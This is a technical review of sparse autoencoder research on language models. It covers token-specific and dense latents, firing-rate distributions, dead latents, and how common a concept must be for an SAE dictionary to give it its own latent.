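Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined the same GPT-2 SAEs and found only 364 single-token latents among 294,912. Of these, 331 were in layer 0 and one was in layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm's test suggests there are thousands.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts. Cho and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest activations of each latent and applied three rules:

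- At least 60% of the activations must be on the same word or its variants.
- The second-strongest activation must be at least 30% weaker than the strongest.
- The token must begin with a space, which marks the start of a word in GPT-2's tokenizer.

Dropping the rule about the space raises the count from 364 to 4,227. Loosening the other two rules as well raises it to 12,847.

The rule about the space removes word fragments, as intended, but it also removes most commas and full stops, which are among the most common tokens. The 30% rule may also exclude common tokens. If the 20 activations are separate occurrences in text, as the first rule implies, a latent that fires equally strongly on every "the" would fail the 30% rule.

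In layer 0, 66.5% of the single-token latents encode tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% encode the 1,000 most common. Cho and colleagues call the middle range a "Goldilocks zone". They think these tokens are common enough to warrant a latent, but not so common that the model can rely on context to represent them.

The middle range contains nine times as many tokens as the top thousand, so this may not be evidence against a simple preference for common tokens. The table corrects for the difference in size by converting the published percentages into approximate counts, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It also assumes that the study's comparison group contains all the other latents in the layer and assigns each one to the token on which it fires most strongly.

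| Frequency rank | Tokens in range | Single-token latents | Single-token latents per 1,000 tokens | Other latents | Other latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 19 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 220 | 24 | 6,500 | 720 |
| above 10,000 | 40,000 | 92 | 2.3 | 12,800 | 320 |

A token in the top thousand is about as likely to have a single-token latent as one in the middle range, and about eight times as likely as a rare token. The top range has only 19 of these latents, so the difference between 19 and 24 means little. The other latents are skewed even more towards common tokens, with nearly five for each token in the top thousand but only one for every three rare tokens. Counted this way, the study's results fit the frequency argument rather well.

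### Over a hundred latents for "the"

A very common token may have few latents that fire on it in every context because it has many that fire on it only in particular contexts. Bricken and colleagues found an extreme case in a one-layer transformer, where one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. They saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops.

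In one study's smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The study's dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower versions of this latent. One fired on "the" in text about machine learning and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Another fired on "the" in abstract algebra and made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely, and a third fired on it in writing about gravitation and made "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more likely.

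A latent that fires on a single token in every context can split in the same way. In a small dictionary, one latent fired on every word-initial "P" that the tokenizer had separated from the rest of its word. Wider dictionaries had many latents for this token, each firing in different contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm saw what may be an earlier stage of this process in GPT-2, where latents shifted from responding to groups of tokens to specific tokens as the SAEs became wider.

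Minimizing average loss favors splitting "the" among more and more latents. By the Zipf estimate given earlier, "the" fills 4.5% of positions. If a hundred latents divided those positions equally, each would fire at 0.045% of positions, which is still five times as often as the noun "window" occurs. The hundredth latent for "the" could therefore lower the loss more than the only latent for "window", even if it removed much less error each time it fired.

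Splitting by context cannot explain the figures from layer 0, though. The RES-JB SAEs read the residual stream as it enters each layer. At layer 0, it contains only the token's embedding (a fixed vector for each token) and information about its position, so "the" in a physics text and "the" in a recipe have the same vector if they are at the same position. The extra latents for common tokens in that layer must depend on position or respond to several tokens at once.

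The explanation is plausible in later layers, but the evidence is indirect. Cho and colleagues matched latents for the same token in two families of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and compared how many later layers changed when they deleted each latent. The counts roughly matched for 93% of the pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of the pairs for function words. They suggest that several latents together represent a frequent function word, and that each SAE divides the representation among its latents differently.

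Another of their results seems to conflict with this. If many latents represent the same function word, deleting one should do little harm. Yet across six models, deleting a latent for a function word lowered the model's score for that word by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 for a content noun. Perhaps their detector mostly finds the most general latent for each word and misses the context-specific ones. A count of all the latents for "the" in a larger model would be better evidence, but the study does not include one.

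### Do token latents matter to the model?

Token latents may also exist because the model itself represents tokens that way. In that case, an SAE that gave every concept equal weight would find them too. Bricken and colleagues consider both possibilities for "the" in physics. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the L1 penalty might lead the SAE to merge them, since one active latent is penalized less than two. Or the model might have a distinct representation for the combination. This would allow sharper predictions, because with separate representations the model could only add its predictions for what follows "the" to its predictions for physics text. The researchers think the model uses such combined representations at least to some extent.

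Cho and colleagues deleted single-token latents to test whether they matter to the model. This time they selected latents whose decoder direction was unusually close to the embedding of one token. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it fired, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in that token's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They compared this change with the effect of deleting other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

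Single-token latents lowered the score significantly more in 178 of the 208 layers tested. The table gives the results for each combination of model and SAE family. The third column counts the layers where a deletion significantly changed the token's standing in at least one later layer. The last column gives the share of latents whose deletion at most doubled the token's rank in the same layer, which suggests other latents could make up for the loss.

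| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop in score | Layers whose deletions affect later layers | Latents whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
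| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, deletions lowered the score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But deletions in the early layers did more damage to the layers that followed.

Llama Scope stands out in the last two columns, but the difference could come from the models, because no model in the study has SAEs from both Llama Scope and another family. In the Gemma models, which allow a fairer comparison, deleting BatchTopK latents for 627 matched tokens disturbed later layers more than deleting Gemma Scope latents did. But in a smaller test of two activation functions at one layer, latents with the function used in Gemma Scope had the larger effect, so the activation function alone does not explain the difference between families.

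Some of the drop in score is due to geometry. If a latent points in nearly the same direction as a token's embedding, subtracting the latent is likely to lower that token's score regardless of what the latent does in the model. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, deleting single-token latents lowered the score by 1.91 on average, while deleting the most closely aligned latents of other kinds lowered it by 1.32. Those other latents were still less closely aligned than the single-token latents, so the comparison may understate how much of the drop is due to geometry.

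Even a clean causal effect would not show whether frequency influenced which features the SAE learned. The model may use both a direction for "the" and a direction for a rare disease, while the SAE has room for only one.

### Token latents in models that have learned nothing

Testing models with random weights is a more direct way to separate what a model learned in training from what was already in the text. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents, for words such as "span" and "nature", in a one-layer transformer with scrambled weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

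The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each original model and on three versions with random weights. The first was the model before any training. The second had random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained weights, and the third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. They also included a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so two occurrences of "small" had nothing in common.

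To see how specific each latent was, the researchers took the passages on which it fired most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t .$$

It is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them.

The random models generally had lower entropy than the trained ones, even in deep layers, so their latents were more closely tied to particular tokens. In one random version of the largest model, a latent in layer 24 fired on "tasks", and a latent in layer 28 fired on the fragment "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, and only they had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their written descriptions well.

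In the control, entropy was high throughout and the descriptions were hardly better than chance. An SAE can therefore learn single-token latents as long as each token has a consistent vector, even if the model has learned nothing. This doesn't show that token latents in trained models are merely artefacts of the text. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores don't reveal what training adds, not that SAEs miss it.

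Text may also be a special case. The researchers cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that a rare word usually has a specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, can be common. Their own results cover one model family and one text dataset, and the descriptions are based on 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

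None of this shows how much of the dictionary goes to common tokens because they are common. Consistent vectors would produce token latents even if every token occurred equally often. Random embeddings could help isolate the effect of frequency, because they contain no information about how common a token is. If common tokens still had more latents per token than rare ones in a fully random model, the cause would have to be the SAE's training text and loss, not anything the model had learned. The entropy measure can't test this, because it gives the same value for a latent that fires only on "the" as for one that fires only on "tasks".

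## How often learned latents fire, from nearly always to never

Firing rates within one trained dictionary can differ by a factor of a million or more. A few latents fire on up to half of all tokens, most fire on far less than 1%, and some never fire.

### Reading a density histogram

Researchers usually show this spread as a density histogram. They run the SAE on a large sample of text, compute each latent's firing rate, and count the latents in each range of rates. The horizontal axis shows the base-10 logarithm of the firing rate, so −2 means one position in 100 and −5 means one in 100,000.

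The height of a bar shows the number of latents, not the amount of activity. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, a hundred latents that each fired at 20% of positions would make up 0.15% of the dictionary and would hardly show in the plot. But they would account for 20 of the 80 latents active at an average position.

Zero has no logarithm, so latents that never fire in the sample are either left out of the plot or shown as a spike at an arbitrary value on the left. The left edge also depends on the sample's length, because a latent that fires rarely can look dead if the sample is too short. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average would meet that criterion 37% of the time if its firings were independent, and more often if they clustered in a few documents.

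### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

A latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens is called a dense or high-frequency latent. By the Zipf estimate given earlier, the comma fills 8.9% of positions, so a latent that fired on every comma and nowhere else would fall short of 10%. The many latents for "the" fire much less often. To pass the threshold in ordinary prose, a latent has to respond to something that many different tokens share.

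The most frequently active latents can respond to specific tokens or to broad categories of text. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers inspected the ten most frequently active features among 30 million in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. One feature responded to commas, another to newlines, and others to content words in general or to places where a sentence or clause could end. The researchers found a plausible interpretation for six of the ten. They were surprised that such features existed, because they expected broad features to split into narrower ones in a dictionary of 30 million.

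*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most dense latents in SAEs have a partner that points in the opposite direction, and that the two never fire together. The likely reason is that a latent's activation cannot be negative. If the model stores a quantity $z$ along one line, and $z$ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the SAE needs two latents to reconstruct it:

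$$z = \max(z, 0) - \max(-z, 0).$$

At most one of the two terms is positive at any position. If $z$ is positive about half the time, each latent fires at up to half of all positions.

The longer study that followed, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measures this pairing with a score. Write $e_i$ for the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. Then

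$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Two opposite latents score close to 1 because both cosines are near −1. Two near-identical latents would also score high, but the researchers checked for such pairs and found none. Most latents with a firing rate above 30% scored over 0.9, and the score rose with firing rate in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's researchers found no opposite pairs in their transcoder. They see no contradiction, since a transcoder learns transformations and doesn't need two opposite ones for a single line.

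The workshop paper also compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. The individual dense latents varied across seeds, but the subspace they span, which contains every direction that can be built by combining them, was stable. The sparsity penalty may explain the difference. A rare concept can be represented by one active latent if that latent's direction matches it exactly, but needs several if the directions are mismatched, so the penalty favours the match. Aligning latents that are active most of the time anyway does little to reduce the penalty, and many different sets of axes reconstruct the same subspace equally well. Someone interpreting a single dense latent may therefore be looking at an arbitrary mixture of two or three signals.

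### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training or reflect something in the activations, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation vector, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead.

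The SAE without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control learned about as many as the original. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training did not remove them.

The experiment is good evidence that the training procedure doesn't produce dense latents from just any data, because if it did, new ones should have appeared after the removal. It is weaker evidence that the language model uses the subspace. The control also matched only the number of latents removed, not the variance, and dense latents probably account for more of the variance than ordinary ones.

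### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | What it tracks | Test for membership | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation above 0.4 in size | throughout for text position, before layer 10 for the others |
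| Context-binding | whichever topic is current in the passage | over 75% of steering changes go the predicted way | middle layers |
| Nullspace | part of the vector with little direct effect on the next token | over 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in that part | mainly the final layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it | dense only in the last layer |
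| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | early layers |
| Principal-component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 | usually one opposite pair per layer |

Context-binding latents seem to have no fixed meaning. In one article, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such latents affect the model, the researchers had it continue a passage while they removed the activation's component along the pair's line and pushed the activation towards one latent or the other. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. It called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from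 other texts. The researchers take this as a sign that the latents represent whatever topic is current in the text, though they can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

The role of the nullspace latents is better understood. Removing one pair in layer 25 lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning that the model spread probability less widely over possible next tokens. The effect was considerably smaller when the scaling step that follows was frozen, so the model appears to use the pair's direction to adjust its confidence.

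Among the alphabet latents, the more specific ones fire less often. A latent for next tokens that begin with "t" fires at 16% of positions, while one for tokens that begin with "br" fires at 0.6%. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, and 21 of them are dense. These 21 make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its dictionary. Each dense latent fires at more than a tenth of positions, so on average at least ten of them are active at a given position.

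More than half of the dense latents fit none of the six classes. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these are noisy mixtures of sparse features. If so, the claim in their paper's title would not hold for those latents.

### Penalising high firing rates

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the opposite course and tried to get rid of dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from the observation that L0, being the sum of all firing rates, is indifferent to how those rates are spread. One latent at 10% costs as much as a hundred latents at 0.1%. They worked with JumpReLU SAEs, in which every latent has its own learned threshold and stays silent below it, and added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. With $p_i$ for the firing rate of latent $i$, the penalty has the form

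$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, the penalty for each firing rises by 1% for a latent active at 0.1% of positions and becomes six times as large for a latent active at half of all positions.

In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most dense latents and left the rest of the frequency histogram nearly unchanged. At equal L0, these SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction than standard JumpReLU SAEs but still compared well with TopK SAEs.

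Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's interpretability score by its firing rate, because a plain average gives a dense, uninterpretable latent no more weight than one that fires once in a million tokens. They describe an extreme case in which an SAE would have an excellent average score even though nearly all its latents encode particular bigrams and a small remainder, as many as the input vector has dimensions, reconstruct everything else. The penalty tended to improve the weighted score, but the unweighted average showed no clear pattern.

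The team remained unsure that the change was an improvement, because the penalty may just split one unreadable dense latent into several unreadable rarer ones. A reader raised a stronger objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the team's write-up: if dense latents are the axes of a subspace that is always active, splitting them moves the dictionary further from the model's features even as its scores improve. The retraining experiment somewhat supports this objection. The penalty doesn't change the model's activations, so the dense signal is still there, and the SAE must either reconstruct it with rarer latents or leave it as error.

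At least one major release has nonetheless penalised dense latents. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An aggressive version of the penalty left no latents that fired more than 10% of the time. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly harder to interpret.

### Testing a Zipf curve against equal rates

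Between the two extremes, firing rates fall off fairly smoothly with rank. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve to the latents of a public SAE from Gao and colleagues and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.982, or 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. He then built an SAE in which the firing rates are fixed in advance. This Feature Choice SAE reverses the TopK rule: each latent keeps the $m_i$ positions in the batch where its response is strongest, with

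$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

for the latent of rank $i$. Ayonrinde set $\alpha$ to 1 and found $\beta$ to be about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. The alternative was to give every latent the same quota. The Zipf version beat the uniform one by more than 10% in loss recovered.

Equal quotas may do badly because concepts occur at very different rates. The batches had 1,536 positions, and 0.8% of latents were active on average, so a uniform quota makes every latent fire about 12 times per batch. A concept present at one position in a million appears in about one batch in 650, so its latent would have to fire on something else in all the others. A signal present at half of all positions would need dozens of latents.

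Ayonrinde takes the result as additional evidence that naturally occurring features are not equally common. The result supports that conclusion, but it does not establish that the model's own features follow Zipf's law. He tested only two distributions, and he based the better-performing one on the firing rates of SAEs already trained on an average loss. He also describes Feature Choice as a final stage of training, after a stage without fixed quotas. If both versions started that way, the uniform version's firing rates had to change much more in the final stage.

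The steepness of the curve also varies. Michaud and colleagues measured shallower slopes in Gemma Scope than Ayonrinde's exponent of 1. Ayonrinde suggests that the curve comes partly from the SAE's training, because latents that happen to be active early receive more gradient, improve faster, and so become useful in more places. If so, latents would fire at somewhat unequal rates even if the model's features were equally common.

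### Latents that hardly ever fire

Histograms of latent firing frequency for early SAEs often had a second hump at the far left, separate from the main one. In the 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, 7% of the latents belonged to this ultra-low-frequency cluster, and another 4% were dead. An informal replication soon afterwards found a far larger cluster, with about 60% of the latents firing less than once in 10,000 tokens.

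Nearly all of these latents had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average), so they tended to fire together rather than represent 60% more concepts. On one input, 95% of them fired. But their decoder directions had little in common. No one could say what the latents responded to, and deleting them only lowered the loss recovered from 92% to 91%.

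A second SAE with a different random seed learned the same shared direction, which suggests that the direction came from the language model's activations rather than from chance. Yet when the replication forced all latents to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around another direction. One proposed explanation was that these latents were dying, because the L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire less and less. But the cluster drifted towards higher firing rates late in training, which fits this explanation poorly. An SAE attached at a different point in a different model had few such latents, so the cluster isn't universal among SAEs.

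Whatever caused the cluster, it is a reason not to assume that every latent on the left side of a histogram represents a rare concept. A latent can also fire rarely because it doesn't represent any concept.

### Dead latents and their remedies

A latent that stops firing usually cannot recover by itself. While inactive, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error supplies no gradient to change its weights. These dead latents are more common in larger dictionaries. Ayonrinde cites a dead-latent rate of 90% for Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE without countermeasures, and 64.7% for Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE, which used countermeasures and ended with about 12 million latents alive.

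Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which restarts dead latents during training and points them at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss instead. It takes the error that the SAE leaves, $e = x - \hat{x}$, reconstructs it as well as possible from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ most responsive dead latents, and penalises the remainder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 .$$

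This loss gives dead latents a gradient again, and their share in the 16-million-latent SAE fell to 7%. Ayonrinde extended it to latents he calls "dying", which are in the rarest quarter and fire less than 60% as often as the fitted Zipf curve predicts for their rank.

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes two ways to prevent latents from dying. The first sets the encoder's biases so that all latents start with the same firing rate, with about 10,000 active at each position. The sparsity pressure then rises from zero over all of training. The second adds a small penalty for every latent that does not fire, which gives silent latents a gradient at every position. Because a typical latent is silent almost everywhere, the penalty needs a very small coefficient, 0.000003 in their setup. The researchers report finding the penalty extremely helpful, but they did not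 test every choice separately.

The Feature Choice SAE has no dead latents because every latent must fill its quota in every batch, but a latent can fill its quota without being useful. In a dictionary of about 6,000 latents, even the lowest Zipf quota is roughly two positions per batch, a firing rate of 0.12%, so a latent for a much rarer concept would have to fire where the concept is absent.

Keeping latents alive frees capacity for rare concepts but does not ensure that latents learn them. The auxiliary loss is averaged over positions, so a dead latent lowers it most by correcting common errors. Resampling may favor rare concepts somewhat more, because it restarts latents at badly reconstructed inputs, which in GPT-2 small were more often rare tokens. But the restarted latents then train on the same average loss as all the others.

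## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which of several hundred everyday concepts had their own latent. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

### Three dictionaries and several hundred concepts

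The SAEs were trained with an L1 loss on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the widths and the rounded shares of dead latents.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over alive latents | Mentions per billion tokens at that frequency |
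|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 85 |

The concepts came from four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each category had 100 to 200 concepts, chosen because each has a one-word name with few other meanings and because their frequencies vary widely.

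The researchers looked for a concept's latent by giving the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noting which latents fired on the last token. Sonnet wrote descriptions of the five that fired most strongly, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but one with "especially Richard Feynman" barely did. The count therefore depends somewhat on Sonnet's phrasing. It also misses any latent that ranked below fifth or fired only on earlier tokens.

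Templeton and colleagues estimated frequencies by searching a stand-in for the SAEs' training text for each name with a space on either side. As they point out, this search counts the verb "lead" as the metal. It also misses "copper" before a comma and any passage that discusses a city without naming it. The result is closer to a token frequency than to a concept frequency.

### One over the number of alive latents

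Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely or never did not. The other categories showed the same pattern, with roughly the same threshold. The share of concepts with a latent rises in an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. For larger dictionaries, the curve is shifted towards rarer concepts. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves approximately overlapped.

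Even the largest dictionary had gaps. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of the extra latents in the larger dictionaries thus made finer distinctions within a common concept, while others represented new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

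Templeton and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that Zipf's law explains the rule, as it would if each concept needed just one latent. The formulas of Michaud and colleagues allow another explanation. With their $\alpha$ for the steepness of concept frequencies and $\beta$ for how quickly extra latents stop helping, the frequency $p^*$ at which a concept gets its first latent works out as

$$p^* \propto N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\,\beta))}$$

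for $N$ latents. A threshold close to $1/N$ implies that the smaller of the two exponents is near zero, but it doesn't reveal which one. So the rule is compatible with one latent per concept under Zipf's law, and also with common concepts taking most of the new latents.

The three dictionaries also can't determine the exponent very precisely, since their numbers of alive latents vary by a factor of about eleven. If the true exponent were −1.2 instead of −1, the threshold would deviate from the rule by a factor of only 1.6 over that range, which might be hard to notice in curves that overlap approximately.

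I would put even less weight on the constant being close to 1, if only because the name search is so crude.

The definition of a dead latent may also make the count of 12 million alive latents too low. A latent that fires at 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ of positions has a more than 40% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token sample, so some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may represent concepts near the threshold.

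### A concept at one token in a hundred million

Suppose that a concept occurs at $10^{-8}$ of positions. With 12 million alive latents, the threshold is about

$$\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8},$$

so the concept is about eight times too rare. The rule implies that a dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents to give it an even chance. Reviving every dead latent in the largest SAE would not be enough, because 34 million alive latents put the threshold at $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

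The other way to get a latent for the concept is to oversample it in the SAE's training text. If the concept appeared eight times as often, its frequency would rise to $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and its chance of getting a latent to about one half. This assumes that the rule still holds when the training mix changes, which Templeton and colleagues did not test.

Making one concept eight times as common would change the training text only slightly. The concept occurs 100 times in 10 billion training tokens. If each occurrence is in a separate 1,000-token document, increasing the number of these documents to 800 would make them 0.008% of the text. Doing the same for 10,000 unrelated concepts would take up 80% of the text, and most other concepts would become much rarer.

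The rule also bears on how much data a larger dictionary needs. In $T$ training tokens, a concept at the threshold occurs about $T/N$ times. If an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times $m$ to learn it, then

$$T = mN,$$

so the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. With $m = 1{,}000$, chosen only for illustration, 12 million latents need 12 billion tokens. Training cost is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so reaching concepts ten times as rare would cost a hundred times as much.

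Minimising the loss for a given budget may lead to a different choice. In the researchers' scaling experiments, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. If that continued, the rarest concepts each larger dictionary could capture would have fewer training examples. Templeton and colleagues think that their dictionaries may have orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet does, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did.

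### What the other latents can still express

The reconstruction may still capture a concept that lacks its own latent, but only if a combination of other latents is specific enough to identify it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, which together identify New York City. Latents for "London" and "residential district", however, would not be enough to distinguish one borough from another.

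The concept can also be present in the activation vector but absent from the reconstruction. A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, can test for it directly in the vector. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared probes with SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts. They scored both by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most occurrences of a concept and raises few false alarms. Probes for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974, while the latents of the best SAEs, each scored on the concept it matched most closely, peaked at about 0.88. The vectors therefore contained information that no SAE isolated as well as the probes did.

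### Artificial data and the limits of the rule

No one seems to have published a repeat of the completeness study on a second language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the paper, reports the same results. Experiments with artificial data support the general finding that sparse autoencoders more readily learn common concepts, but they don't confirm the exact threshold.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each activation vector is a sparse mixture of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, each representing a concept. Every concept occurs in 0.625% of samples in one version, while in the other, frequencies range from about 6% down to 0.0003%, with roughly the same average. When frequencies varied, every type of SAE tested recovered only the most common concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs should learn the same features each time they are retrained.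 In its experiment with artificial concepts grouped into clusters, a cluster's features were reproducible if the cluster received enough latents for its number of dimensions. With larger dictionaries, more clusters received enough latents.

The setup of *SynthSAEBench* shows why $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of latents, can't be a universal threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, the rarest of which occurs in 0.05% of samples. With a threshold of 1/4,096, or 0.024%, all 16,384 concepts would probably have a latent, but there are only a quarter as many latents. If each concept takes one latent and the most common come first, the threshold is the frequency of the $N$th most common concept. That frequency is near $1/N$ only for some frequency distributions, apparently including the one in Sonnet's case.

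When a dictionary is too narrow, a common concept's latent may also carry traces of rarer concepts that have no latent of their own, because minimizing squared error favors latents that blend several concepts.

Even a concept well above the threshold can fail to get its own latent if training goes badly. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs on the same benchmark, and these recovered the true directions poorly, although even the rarest concept was eight times as common as the rule requires. The researchers sorted the concepts into five frequency bands and counted how many in each had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its true direction. The modified training recipes, which had raised the average scores, also helped with the rarest concepts. But the recipes had different sparsity targets, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

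### Bird photographs and a missing purple

Annotated images provide a test on real models, though not on language. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the internal vectors of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. One of their datasets contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose firing best matched the labels.

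Klotz and colleagues found that an SAE with 256 latents failed on a rare concept, purple underparts. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this to rarity, since very few birds in the dataset have the attribute. That is plausible, but it is a single example, and they give no frequency to compare with a threshold. The attribute also combines a colour with a body part, and the SAE had trouble with another such combination. For orange upperparts, three of the four images showed birds that were orange underneath.

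Wider dictionaries did not steadily improve the match on the bird data. With CLIP, the scores peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for the greater chance of accidental matches in a larger dictionary. Reconstruction of unseen images also got worse as both types of SAE grew, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting. Extra latents may help little when the data contain too few examples to train them.

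### Whose training data sets the threshold

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data. A concept that was rare in one was therefore rare in the other, and they say they can't tell how much each frequency matters. The SAE's training text determines how often a latent would be useful, $p_c$. The model's training data may determine how strongly the model represents the concept, and so how much error a latent could remove each time, $D_c$. Either a weak representation or too few examples would leave a concept without a latent.

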